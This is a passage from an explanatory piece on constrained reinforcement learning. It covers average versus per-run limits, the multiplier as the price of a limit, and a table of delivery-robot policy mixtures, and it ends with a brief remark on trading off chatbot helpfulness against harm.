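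Average limits can also lead to odd plans. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot permanently to either a hilly district or a flat one. The robot might meet an average limit of 2.5 kWh by using 4 kWh in the hills and 1 kWh on the flat. If it is sent to the hills, it exceeds the limit for the rest of its life, and the only justification is that it would have used less in a district it never visits. Limits on each run don't have this problem.

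The engineer can choose a different kind of limit for each objective. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with three limits. Fuel use must stay within its limit at every moment so that the vehicle reaches its destination, carbon dioxide emissions only have to stay within their limit on average, and the probability of too much wear and tear must stay below a set level.

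### What a limit costs

Critics can also say that a limit is as arbitrary as a weight and ask, for example, why it is 2.5 kWh and not 3. Some limits have an independent source, such as the capacity of a charging point, a law or the collision record of human drivers. Many others, like the 1.495 for the language model, are just numbers that gave acceptable results.

The multiplier is a partial answer, because it is the number of extra deliveries the robot could make if the limit rose by 1 kWh, as long as the same two policies stay in the mixture. The last column of the table again uses a value of 25 cents per delivery.

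| Energy limit | Best mixture | Deliveries per hour | Multiplier | Value of one more kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kWh | 25% B, 75% D | 10.25 | 4.5 | $1.13 |
| 2.5 kWh | 75% B, 25% D | 14.75 | 4.5 | $1.13 |
| 4 kWh | 50% A, 50% B | 18.5 | 1.5 | 37.5 cents |
| 6 kWh | A only | 20 | 0 | Nothing |

If electricity costs 30 cents per kWh, a limit of 2.5 makes the company give up $1.13 of deliveries to save 30 cents. Someone who chose 2.5 because it sounded moderate should probably raise it. Every increase up to 5 kWh earns more than it costs, which matches the result for the designer who valued a kWh at 1.2 deliveries and got A. If the limit comes from the charging point, the company can use the multiplier to price an upgrade. Another 0.5 kWh would add 2.25 deliveries, worth 56 cents an hour, for 15 cents of electricity.

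The multiplier is less informative when the units are obscure. In a chatbot with learned scores, it gives the helpfulness points lost for each point of harm avoided, which is as hard to judge as the weight it replaced. The engineer would first have to translate both scores into terms people can assess, such as how many more harmful answers a looser limit would allow and how many more users would get the help they asked for.
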